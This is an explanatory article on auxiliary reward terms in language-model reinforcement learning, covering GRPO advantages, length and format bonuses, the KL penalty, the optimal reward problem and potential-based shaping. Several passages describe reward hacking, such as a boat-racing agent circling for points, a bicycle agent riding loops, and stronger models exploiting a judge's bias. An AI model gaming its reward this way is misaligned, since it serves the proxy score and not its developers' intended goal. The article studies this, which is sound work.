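# Auxiliary reward terms in language-model training: when they help and when they distort

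## What is an auxiliary reward term, and how does it enter training?

Reinforcement learning improves a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, to imitate worked examples. The score measures something about the model's output, such as whether the final answer matches the answer key. Developers often add other numbers to that score, such as a bonus for putting the answer in the right place or a deduction for running too long. Each added number is an auxiliary reward term, and the original score is the main reward.

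Auxiliary reward terms are common enough that the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts published examples by target: response length, adherence to a format, style, grammar and readability, and progress through the steps of a problem.

### The training loop

A developer might train a model to solve competition mathematics problems. Each round of training starts with a prompt, in this case a problem with a known answer. The model writes several attempts, called rollouts, sampling each one at random from its own distribution over possible texts. A grader gives each rollout a numerical score, and an optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make the higher-scoring rollouts slightly more probable and the lower-scoring ones slightly less probable. The next round begins with the adjusted model.

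Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a rule for choosing actions. Yang and colleagues describe the state as the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so the only randomness is in the policy's choice of token. The reward is typically zero at every token until the last, when the grader scores the whole text.

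DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for 10,400 steps. Each step used 16 rollouts, or attempts, on each of 32 questions. That makes over five million attempts, far too many for people to read, so the grader has to be automatic.

The reward can come from a rule that compares the final answer with the answer key, or from a test suite that runs the model's code. For qualities that no rule captures, developers train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, or they prompt another language model to act as judge. DeepSeek's researchers used only rules to train R1-Zero on mathematics, code and logic, because they had found that learned reward models are prone to exploitation in large-scale runs.

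None of these graders measures exactly what the developer wants. For the maths model, the intended objective might be sound reasoning that reaches a true answer and that a reader can follow. A match with the answer key is a proxy, a measurable score used in place of that objective. A lucky guess earns the full score, and so does a chain of errors that happen to cancel out.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy score in ways that do not serve the intended objective. In a well-known example that Yang and colleagues retell, an agent in a boat-racing game earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning the race. It learned to circle in a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the course. The item points were arguably an auxiliary term, and they would have done no harm to an agent that was going to finish anyway.

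### From scores to updates

The optimiser uses a policy gradient method. For each rollout, the method calculates the direction in which to shift the parameters to make that exact text more probable. It multiplies each direction by a number reflecting how well the rollout scored, adds up the results, and moves the parameters a small step along the sum.

The raw score is a poor multiplier because, if every score is positive, training raises the probability of every sampled text, good or bad, and noise obscures the useful differences between them. In practice, the multiplier is therefore the advantage, which is how much better the rollout did than expected for that prompt. Training makes the text more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

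That requires an estimate of what to expect. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method behind much early work on language models, gets it from a second network, often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dispenses with the second network and compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other. If a group of $G$ rollouts receives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

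$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where $r$ stands for all the rewards in the group and std is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. When the grader scores only the finished text, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. A good step inside a failed solution therefore gets the same downward push as the mistake that ruined it.

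Suppose the maths model makes four attempts at a problem and the grader scores them 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, so each score lies 0.5 above or below it, and the four squared differences add up to 1. Dividing that sum by three (one less than the number of attempts) and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.577. Each attempt's advantage is its difference from the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is +0.866 for the two correct attempts and −0.866 for the two wrong ones.

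Dividing by four instead of three would have given plus and minus 1. Published formulas usually contain only "std", without specifying which standard deviation to use, but *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through a case where two rollouts with different totals receive −0.7071 and +0.7071, which match the sample standard deviation. All the worked figures below use the sample standard deviation too.

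The formula depends only on differences in reward within a group. When all the attempts at a prompt earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to learning from reward. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore discards prompts on which the model's attempts are all correct or all wrong and samples others until the batch is full. Multiplying every reward by ten also leaves the advantages unchanged, so the influence of an auxiliary term depends on how much it varies between attempts, compared with the variation in the rest of the score.

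### The combined reward

With auxiliary terms $r_1, r_2, \dots$ and weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the grader's total for a rollout is usually a plain sum, shown here on the left:

$$R = r_{\text{main}} + \sum_k w_k\, r_k \qquad\qquad R = r_{\text{main}} + \sum_k w_k\, r_k\,[\,r_{\text{main}} \ge t\,]$$

In the conditioned form, on the right, the bracket equals 1 when the main reward is at least a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary terms therefore count only for rollouts that meet the threshold.

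In the maths example, the main reward is correctness: 1 if the final answer matches the key, 0 if not. The auxiliary terms are a format term, worth 1 when the answer sits inside a required pair of tags, and a length term, worth 1 when the response stays within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues used that limit when they trained maths models on correctness and length together. Such a limit is useful in practice because, according to *JudgeRLVR* (2026), many models trained mainly on final answers drift towards trying one branch after another and revising as they go, producing long transcripts.

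Both auxiliary terms have a weight of 0.5 in this example. All of the four attempts use the tags correctly, but only the second and fourth stay within the length limit.

| Attempt | Correct | In tags | Within limit | Advantage, correctness only | Advantage, all three terms | Advantage, length term conditioned on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | +0.866 | +0.387 | +0.500 |
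| 2 | no | yes | yes | −0.866 | −0.387 | −0.833 |
| 3 | no | yes | no | −0.866 | −1.162 | −0.833 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | +0.866 | +1.162 | +1.167 |

The format term has no effect here because it added 0.5 to every total and subtracting the mean removed it. This happens quickly in real runs. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, cites one project in which the format reward typically reached its maximum within about 60 steps. After that, a format term has little effect unless the model makes a formatting error.

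The length term, by contrast, has changed what the model learns from this problem. The plain sum cuts the push towards the first attempt, which is correct but long, by more than half, and it penalises the second attempt much less for being wrong. With a length weight of 1, the two attempts would tie, and above 1 the short wrong answer would score higher than the long correct one. Conditioning the length term on correctness prevents this, because a wrong answer then gets no reward for being short. Yang and colleagues point out more generally that every added component gives the policy something new to exploit.

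Some recipes have no separate format reward. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses a single yes-or-no reward, and its grader reads only the answer inside the tags, so the correctness check also enforces the format. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits format rewards on the grounds that they can hinder exploration, the model's discovery of new and better ways to answer. There is little evidence on either side. According to the survey of reproductions, no rigorous ablation (a repeat of the training run with one component removed) was known to show a benefit from the format reward as of May 2025.

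### The KL penalty

One widely used addition concerns the model itself and measures nothing about the quality of the answer. The KL penalty is a charge for drifting away from the starting model. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid q)}\right]$$

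Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, $q$ is the prompt and $o$ is an output sampled from the policy. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to outputs, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the divergence is penalised. The usual justification for the penalty is that a learned reward model can be over-optimised, and keeping the policy near its starting point limits the damage.

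Where the KL penalty enters training depends on the algorithm. In standard PPO, developers subtract it from the reward at each token, which makes it an auxiliary reward term in the strict sense. *DeepSeekMath* moved it from the reward to the loss, the quantity the optimiser minimises, to avoid complicating the advantage calculation. As a result, dividing by the group's standard deviation does not affect the penalty.

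The strength of the KL penalty varies. The coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where the developers also replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model moved more than how far it ended up from its starting point. *DAPO* drops the penalty altogether, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its initial distribution. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* also omit it, to encourage exploration. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), a recipe for models that consult a search engine, still keeps a KL coefficient alongside several separately normalised rewards.

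### What a term is for

Designers add terms for three different purposes, and the formula for the combined reward looks the same in every case.

One purpose of an auxiliary reward term is to help a limited learner find good outputs. A model that never samples a correct solution gets the same score for every attempt and learns nothing, however accurate the grader. Rewarding intermediate steps can give those attempts different scores. A related problem is that a single score at the end may be too little to guide a model through complex mathematics, so *DeepSeekMath* tried rewards at the end of each reasoning step. The designer wants the steps only as a means to the intended objective, so the term has worked if the trained model does better on that objective, measured with the term left out of the score.

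An auxiliary term can also correct a flaw in the main reward. Language models acting as judges tend to favour wordy answers, a bias that Yang and colleagues list among the known weaknesses of the approach. A length penalty could offset it. Checking whether the correction worked requires a separate measure, such as careful human ratings, because the judge's score is itself biased. A fall in that score might even be a good sign.

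The last purpose is to express a second goal that the designer has. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a chain of reasoning. For its successor, R1, the developers added a term equal to the share of words in the target language. Their ablation showed that the term slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because people find the result more readable. That was reasonable because readability was one of their goals. If they had added the term to improve reasoning, the ablation would have been a reason to remove it.

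The same auxiliary term can serve different purposes in different training runs, and length penalties are a good example. *DAPO* cut off responses at a maximum length and at first gave the truncated ones a punitive score, so sound reasoning could be penalized merely for being long. *DAPO* later treated this as noise in the reward. Its remedy included a graded length penalty, zero up to 16,384 tokens and falling steadily to −1 at 20,480, which was judged by stability and accuracy. When this penalty was added, the score on AIME 2024, a demanding American mathematics competition, rose from 38 to 41. The changes were cumulative, so the three-point gain holds only for the order in which they were added.

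Liu and colleagues wanted short answers for efficiency, so they used their own method to train a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on both correctness and length. The share of its AIME responses over 4,000 tokens fell from 85.6% to 0.2%, and its AIME accuracy fell from 55.4% to 53.1%. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they don't isolate the effect of the length term. A drop in accuracy like this would count against a term meant to help the model get more problems right, but it may well be acceptable to a designer who wants brevity.

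In the running example, the designer includes the length term because they want shorter answers and will give up a little accuracy to get them. The format term is there to help the model learn. The grader checks only the text inside the tags, so early in training a correct answer written elsewhere earns no reward, and the format bonus encourages the model to put its answers inside the tags. The designer would not give up any accuracy for this formatting, and could drop the term once the model uses the tags consistently.

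## Why can a reward that differs from the goal serve the goal better?

The best reward for training an agent can differ from the designer's goal because real agents can't perfectly maximise whatever reward they are given. If the maths model could, a bonus for using answer tags would be pointless, since its designer doesn't care about the tags for their own sake.

In reinforcement learning, the same reward function normally both scores the agent's behaviour and guides its learning or planning. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a chess program. The designer wants the program to win, but a win is a sparse signal to learn from because it comes only at the end of a game. A bonus for capturing the opposing queen gives feedback much earlier, even though the designer doesn't value the capture in itself.

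Sorg takes another example from evolution. Many people stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. Following Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, he explains that people are poor at telling snakes apart and may not survive a mistake, so a fear of all snakes makes up for that weakness.

### The optimal reward problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto posed the general problem in 2009. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it as a theory of how evolution selects what animals find rewarding. Sorg's version replaces evolution with a designer. The objective reward measures what the designer wants. The internal reward is what the agent actually tries to maximise. The designer looks for the internal reward with which this particular agent scores highest on the objective:

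$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U_O(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\right]$$

Here $G(R)$ is the agent $G$ running on an internal reward $R$ from the set of candidates $\mathcal{R}$, and $M$ is its environment. Their interaction produces a history $h$ of observations and actions, and $U_O(h)$ is the total objective reward over that history. To test a candidate, the designer builds the agent with it, lets the agent act, and adds up the objective reward.

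If the candidate rewards include the objective reward itself, the best candidate does at least as well as the objective reward, because the designer can always pick that one. This holds for almost any agent. Whether another reward does better depends on what the agent is bad at.

In language-model training, the internal reward corresponds to the combined score, and the objective reward to the intended objective, provided the designer can measure it. The internal reward and the combined score are also close in form, since most experiments on the optimal reward problem used a weighted sum of the objective reward and one or two auxiliary terms.

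Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment shows how far the two rewards can differ. An agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and fish in another. To the designer, a worm is worth 0.04 and a fish 1. Fishing is harder to learn because the agent has to pick up a worm and carry it around barriers to the fish without eating it. The agent learns by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. The run ends after a fixed number of steps.

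The agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. In runs of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it had too little time left to benefit from the skill, so the best internal reward reversed the designer's preference, giving a high score for worms and a heavy penalty for fish. In runs of 26,000 steps or more, the best internal reward favoured fish and penalised worms, which stopped the agent from settling for worms. An agent trained on the objective reward didn't switch to fishing until runs lasted about 40,000 steps.

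Adding a constant to every reward changes how a Q-learning agent explores. To make the comparison fair, Sorg added the best constant he could find to the objective reward for each run length. The objective reward still did worse than the best internal reward at every length.

### Six agents

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) linked the benefit of a reward that differs from the goal to the agent's boundedness, meaning its limits in computation, memory, planning or representation of the world. They defined six agents by varying which reward the agent maximises and how freely the designer can choose its other settings, such as planning depth or learning rate. The designer judges all six by the objective reward.

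| | Designer's usual settings | Best settings within the limits | Best settings with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective reward** | A: conventional agent | B: best conventional agent | C: unbounded, objective reward |
| **Best internal reward** | D: conventional settings, better reward | E: boundedly optimal agent | F: unbounded, any reward |

Performance can't fall from left to right or top to bottom, because each move gives the designer more options and takes none away. A therefore does no better than B, and B no better than C. Likewise, D does no better than E, and E no better than F. Each agent in the top row also does no better than the one beneath it.

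C and F, the two unbounded agents, perform equally well. With no limits on the agent, the designer can build one that maximises the objective reward perfectly, and no other reward could improve on that. The possible gain from a different reward therefore shrinks to nothing as the limits loosen. Sorg and colleagues wrote the conjecture about "E and F", but their argument concerns C and F, and Sorg's thesis makes the claim for those two.

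Sorg and colleagues' central claim is that in many environments E does strictly better than B, meaning that within the same limits, a designer who can change the reward gets a better agent than one who can't. Testing this directly would require finding the best possible settings, which is intractable, so they instead compared A with an approximation of D, keeping the agent fixed and changing only its reward. This shows that a better reward can help a given agent, but it doesn't rule out that a designer could have achieved the same gain by tuning the agent's other settings.

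### Five experiments

The experiment on planning depth used a 3 × 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent received an objective reward of 1 for each worm it ate. It learned how its actions changed its situation and chose each move by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it needed to look eight steps ahead to find any reward, so an agent that looked three steps ahead would often find none and move at random.

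The internal reward added a bonus for actions that the agent hadn't taken recently:

$$R_I(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

The feature $\phi_E$ is 1 just after the agent eats and 0 otherwise, and $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the agent last took action $a$ in situation $s$. The bonus is zero for an action taken one step ago and approaches $\beta_c$ for one not taken in a long time, so the agent explores the corridors systematically. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9. They measured performance over 200,000 steps and averaged it over 200 trials.

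The bonus helped only at planning depths between 0 and 8, where the gain was large. At some of these depths, it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning. At depth 0 the agent didn't plan, so it moved at random whatever the reward, and at depth 8 and above the objective reward already produced optimal behaviour. Sorg and colleagues suggested that other kinds of limit would follow the same pattern, with the largest benefit at an intermediate level and none at either extreme.

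In the hidden-food experiment, the agent could plan arbitrarily far ahead but couldn't see the worm until they were in the same square. In the next two experiments, the agent had a flawed model of its surroundings. The table shows worms eaten per step.

| Agent | Hidden food | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Objective reward | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
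| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Reference agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

When the food was hidden, the agent that maximised the objective reward ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random found about 1,200. The reward-maximising agent treated what it could currently observe as a complete description of its situation, so it had no record of which corridors it had just found empty. Its model predicted food where it had found food before, and the agent, planning perfectly with this model, kept returning to the same place.

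The recency bonus broke the loop and raised the total to about 14,900 worms, roughly 65% of what an unbounded agent achieved by remembering where it had looked. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency, so the auxiliary term had almost seven times the weight of the main reward. Singh and colleagues also ran the task with the same weights for only 10,000 steps and found the same ranking, with about 1 worm for the objective reward, 61 for random movement and 409 for the bonus.

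The Dark Room contained two squares that the agent's location sensor couldn't tell apart. With the objective reward, the agent kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best internal reward included a heavy penalty for visiting places where the agent's recent predictions had been wrong. It also included a small bonus for unfamiliar actions, since a new agent predicts badly everywhere and has to explore before it can improve. With this reward, the agent went around the room instead of through it.

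Its score of 0.0895 almost matches the reference agent's 0.0903, but the reference agent also avoids the room. The penalty produced good behaviour for this agent, though a more capable agent that could keep track of its position in the dark would probably have gone straight through.

The Windy task replaced the dark room with a fan that blew the agent away from the worm, and the agent's model could not represent the wind. Sorg and colleagues tested each task's best reward in the other task. The Dark Room reward scored 0.0782 in Windy, and the Windy reward scored 0.0896 in the Dark Room. Rounding the weights made little difference. The same reward worked in both tasks because the agent had the same kind of weakness in both, though two small grids with a safe detour are a weak test of generality.

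Sorg and colleagues built these four tasks to expose particular limits and chose the auxiliary terms with those limits in mind. The results prove that a different reward can help, but not how often it would help in tasks that weren't designed to show this. The fifth experiment therefore used Acrobot, a standard benchmark in which a two-link arm must swing its tip above a line by applying torque at the middle joint. The objective was to complete 50 attempts in as few steps as possible.

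A Q-learning agent whose estimates had limited resolution did better when its reward was the height of the tip minus 0.1. This helped at every resolution except the coarsest, where the agent's estimates were too crude to use the height information. From many starting points, changing the reward helped more than adjusting the resolution. This is some evidence that tuning other settings would not have produced the same gain, but resolution was the only setting varied.

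An auxiliary term can also draw the agent away from the goal. In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to open boxes to get food, and it did better when rewarded for opening them as well as for eating. With some other rewards, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but spent too little time eating.

### The cost of finding a better reward

These results all leave out the computation needed to search for a better reward. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) therefore separated two claims in *Strong Mitigation*. Weak mitigation means that a better internal reward exists. Strong mitigation means that finding it is a better use of computation than making the agent better at pursuing the objective reward.

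One test of strong mitigation split the available computation between an agent that chose actions and a second process that adjusted the agent's reward according to how well the agent did on the objective. In a small foraging task, the split improved performance when the designer had less than about 0.22 milliseconds of computing time per decision. With more time, the designer did better by letting the agent plan further ahead on the objective reward.

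The approach also worked in Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ possible positions on the standard board. Searching for a reward nearly doubled the computing time per move for one of the strongest configurations. But at equal computing time, agents with learned rewards beat a fixed opponent more often than agents that tried only to win.

But the search could fail. In a taxi-driving task, one method for choosing rewards worked well when the agent started with an accurate model and badly when it had to learn one. Bratman and colleagues suggested that the search might have failed because the effect of a given reward kept changing as the agent learned.

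That difficulty matters for language models, which change throughout training. Searching for a good reward also takes much more compute for them, since a fair test of one auxiliary term may take a complete training run. But Bratman and colleagues noted that a search requiring a lot of compute can still be worthwhile if the designer uses the resulting reward for long enough. A developer who expects to reuse a training recipe many times could justify more searching than one who will use it once.

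Sorg's thesis also offers a reason why an agent's limits matter so much. A designer can use rewards to specify what to achieve or how to achieve it. At one extreme, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise leaves the agent to work out how to get there. At the other, a reward of 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other dictates the agent's behaviour at every step, even if its model of the world is wrong. Sorg argues that the less limited an agent is, the better it can do with a reward close to the goal.

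He also shows that potential-based shaping, a popular way of adding rewards that leaves the best possible behaviour unchanged, isn't always the best choice for a limited agent. Leaving that behaviour unchanged can hurt such an agent, because it may do better by giving up on a route it can't navigate, as the agent in the Dark Room did.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, studied the wider problem of finding the best program for a given machine. Changing the reward is one way to search for such a program. It is practical because the designer can leave the rest of the agent unchanged, much as a developer can add a term to a language model's score without rewriting the optimiser.

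### The limits of a language model in training

None of these experiments involved a language model, so the case for applying the theory to language models depends on similarities between the limits of these small agents and those of a model in training.

Correct answers may be rare among the model's attempts, and training uses only a few attempts per prompt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of 16 contains no correct answer 85% of the time. When correctness is the only reward, every advantage in such a group is zero, so the group provides no training signal. Reducing that 85% to 5% would take almost 300 attempts per prompt. An auxiliary term that scores better failures above worse ones could provide a signal with far fewer.

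The gain should again be largest for models of intermediate ability. At a success rate of 10%, only about 19% of the groups of 16 contain no correct answer, so the extra term is needed less often. A model too weak to make any partial progress would earn the same score on every attempt even with the extra term, so it would learn nothing from the term.

Language-model training is also limited in length, and a developer with a small budget might have only a few hundred steps. Fish-or-Bait suggests that the best reward depends on the number of steps, because an agent can spend most of a short run learning a strategy it never has time to use. The comparison is imperfect because Sorg counted everything the agent ate while it was learning, whereas a language-model developer usually cares only about the finished model. Poor answers early in training do no harm in themselves, although slow progress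 uses computing time.

Another shared limit is imperfect credit assignment. GRPO has trouble distinguishing a sound step from the error that ruined the solution. Acrobot's objective had a similar weakness, since each step received the same penalty whether or not it raised the arm. Adding the height of the tip to the reward made it possible to distinguish good movements from bad ones before the attempt ended. Rewards for individual reasoning steps might do the same for a language model, if the grader can recognise a good step.

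### Measuring the objective

The most important difference between these experiments and language-model training is how the designer chooses the reward. The researchers could measure exactly what they wanted, by counting worms or timing the robot arm. In the box experiment, Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 candidate rewards and ranked them by the amount of food eaten. Language-model developers often can't measure their goal this directly.

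Sorg says he assumes that designers know their own preferences, and he describes what can happen when they don't. The designer of a self-driving car might reward it for arriving and penalise it for crashing, then find that it drives on the hard shoulder because nobody thought to forbid that. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from this problem. Designers usually write a reward with particular training situations in mind, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wants and interpret it in light of those situations.

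For competition mathematics, a developer can come fairly close to the original method by training the model with and without an auxiliary term and comparing accuracy on new problems, although accuracy is only a proxy for sound reasoning. The developer may also measure things the model never has access to during training. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) allows for this in its formal account, where the designer can observe more than the agent.

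The problem is worse for qualities such as helpfulness, where the developer may have only a learned reward model or a language-model judge. If the developer uses the judge's score to choose among auxiliary terms, the guarantee applies only to that score. The best term can't lower the score compared with training on it alone, but it may still make the answers worse. Testing many candidates could even increase this risk, since the winning term might score high because of a flaw in the judge. The developer therefore needs a separate measure to compare the terms, even if it is impractical to use throughout training.

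### When the model gets stronger

If auxiliary terms help by compensating for a model's limits, a term that suits a weak model may be useless or harmful for a stronger one. This is an inference from the theory and the small-agent experiments, neither of which tested it on language models.

The clearest case of a term becoming useless is the recency bonus, which added nothing once the agent could plan eight steps ahead. Fish-or-Bait shows actual harm, using a longer run in place of a stronger agent. The best reward for a run of 25,000 steps kept the agent eating worms. When Sorg kept the agent on that reward for longer, it fell behind an agent that had learned to fish at around 26,000 steps.

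The height reward in Acrobot has a weakness of the same kind. It is positive whenever the tip is above 0.1, and an attempt ends when the tip reaches 0.5. An agent skilled enough to keep the tip between those heights could collect reward indefinitely without finishing. The Q-learning agent did well partly because it wasn't good enough at maximising its reward to do this.

Something similar could happen to the maths model. Its reward might be 1 for a correct answer plus a bonus of 0.5 for following the main steps of a reference solution. While the model is weak, all four of its attempts at a problem may be wrong, with only one following the steps. That attempt gets an advantage of +1.5 and the others get −0.5, which gives the model something to learn from. Later, all four attempts may be correct, with three following the reference and one finding a shorter proof. The three get +0.5, and the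 shorter proof gets −1.5. Reducing the bonus wouldn't help, because correctness no longer varies within the group and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the smaller weight.

One response is to change the reward as the learner changes. In an example from *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a learner starts by choosing actions at random. The designer gives the worst action the maximum penalty and every other action the maximum reward, and the learner drops the worst action. The designer then recalculates the reward, giving the second-worst action the maximum penalty instead of the maximum reward. Without this change, the reward would never have steered the learner away from the second-worst action. This method requires the designer to rank the actions, which a language-model developer often can't do.

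Some terms fade without anyone adjusting them. The Dark Room penalty depended on the agent's prediction errors, so it would have shrunk towards zero for an agent with an accurate model. The format bonus also fades once every attempt uses the tags. A bonus for following a reference solution doesn't fade, so a developer who moves it to a stronger model should test it again.

The argument applies only to terms that help the model learn. Other terms correct a flaw in the main reward, such as a judge's preference for wordy answers. A stronger model may need these as much as a weaker one, or more, because a model that is better at maximising its reward is also better at exploiting the flaw.

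## Which added terms leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop, collecting reward on every lap. Each lap produced a net gain because the agent lost less by riding away from the goal than it gained by riding towards it. If the loss had matched the gain, a full lap would have earned nothing. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give this as the general condition for tasks without discounting: the added rewards around any cycle of states must sum to zero.

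DeepMind (2020) explains the boat-racing agent similarly. The item reward made circling the best policy, so a stronger learner would only have circled more reliably.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that can't change which policy is best. The designer picks a function Φ, the potential, which gives every state a number. For the bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the goal. The added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

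$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Without discounting, $\gamma$ is 1 and the added reward is the change in potential.

The proof adds up these rewards over a whole episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

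Each intermediate state's potential is added at the end of one step and subtracted at the start of the next, so it cancels, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. The designer removes the last term by setting the final state's potential to zero. (If the task never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, the factor $\gamma^T$ shrinks that term to zero, provided the potential is bounded.) That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected total therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

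Suppose the bicycle starts three units from the goal, the potential is minus the distance, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The direct route takes three steps.

| Step | Distance before | Distance after | Added reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 + 1 = 1.0 | 0.81 |
| **Total** | | | | **3.00** |

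An agent that turns back after the first step and then rides to the goal takes five steps and earns 1.2, −0.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which also add up to 3 after discounting. An agent that never moves earns 0.3 a step, which comes to 3 after discounting over an unlimited number of steps. If reaching the goal earns 10, the discounted value of that reward is 8.1 for the direct route, 6.56 for the detour and 0 for standing still. The shaping adds the same 3 to each of these, so their ranking is the same as it would be without shaping.

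Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential-based form is necessary if the designer knows nothing more about the environment, because any other added reward may make a worse policy look best. In a particular environment, other terms can be harmless, such as a small bonus for an action that was already the best. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that such terms exist in any non-trivial environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

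A term that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged can still affect how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for Q-learning and similar methods, shaping leads to the same updates as starting the estimates of future reward from the potential instead of the usual initial values. The potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, and a poor guess can slow learning.

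The ideal potential would be the total reward that the best policy collects from each state onward. The best action would then earn zero at every step and any worse action less than zero, so an agent that can look only one step ahead could still choose correctly. But a designer who could calculate this potential would already have solved the task.

### Shaping in text generation

For language models trained with GRPO, the same cancellation has an awkward consequence, which follows directly from the two formulas. Suppose the developer of the maths model gives each partial solution a potential, such as an estimate of the chance that the model will finish it correctly. Finished outputs have a potential of zero, and there is no discounting. The added rewards over a rollout then sum to $0-\Phi(q)$, where $q$ is the prompt. All the rollouts in a group share that prompt, so each total falls by the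 same amount:

$$r_i' = r_i - \Phi(q) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad A_i' = \frac{r_i' - \operatorname{mean}(r')}{\operatorname{std}(r')} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)} = A_i$$

If four attempts at a problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1 and the prompt has a potential of 0.3, the totals become 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.7. The advantages are still plus and minus 0.866, so the model receives exactly the same update even though the developer has scored every partial solution.

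Any auxiliary term that changes these advantages therefore isn't potential-based. A length penalty affects training only because it penalizes some rollouts for a prompt more than others, so Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it. The same is true of a format bonus. Such terms may still be harmless for a particular task. For example, with a bonus for answer tags, a correct answer still gets the highest reward if the model can always put its answer in the tags.

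It is easy to forget to set the potential to zero when the output ends. Suppose the potential counts how many steps of a reference solution the model has covered. If the developer leaves it at 4 when the output ends, the total reward includes a bonus of 4 for covering those steps. Like other ordinary auxiliary terms, this bonus can change which output is best. The same happens if the developer cuts off a response at the length limit without returning its potential to zero.

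Shaping can make a difference when the training method assigns credit within an output, for example by scoring each token on the rewards that follow it. From position $t$ onwards, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so the token's score is the rollout's reward minus the potential at that point. A wrong answer then counts heavily against a token written when the solution looked promising and only slightly against one written when it was already failing. The second network in PPO provides a similar comparison. Subtracting the potential doesn't change the direction of the update on average, because the potential is fixed before the model chooses the next token, but it can make the update less noisy.

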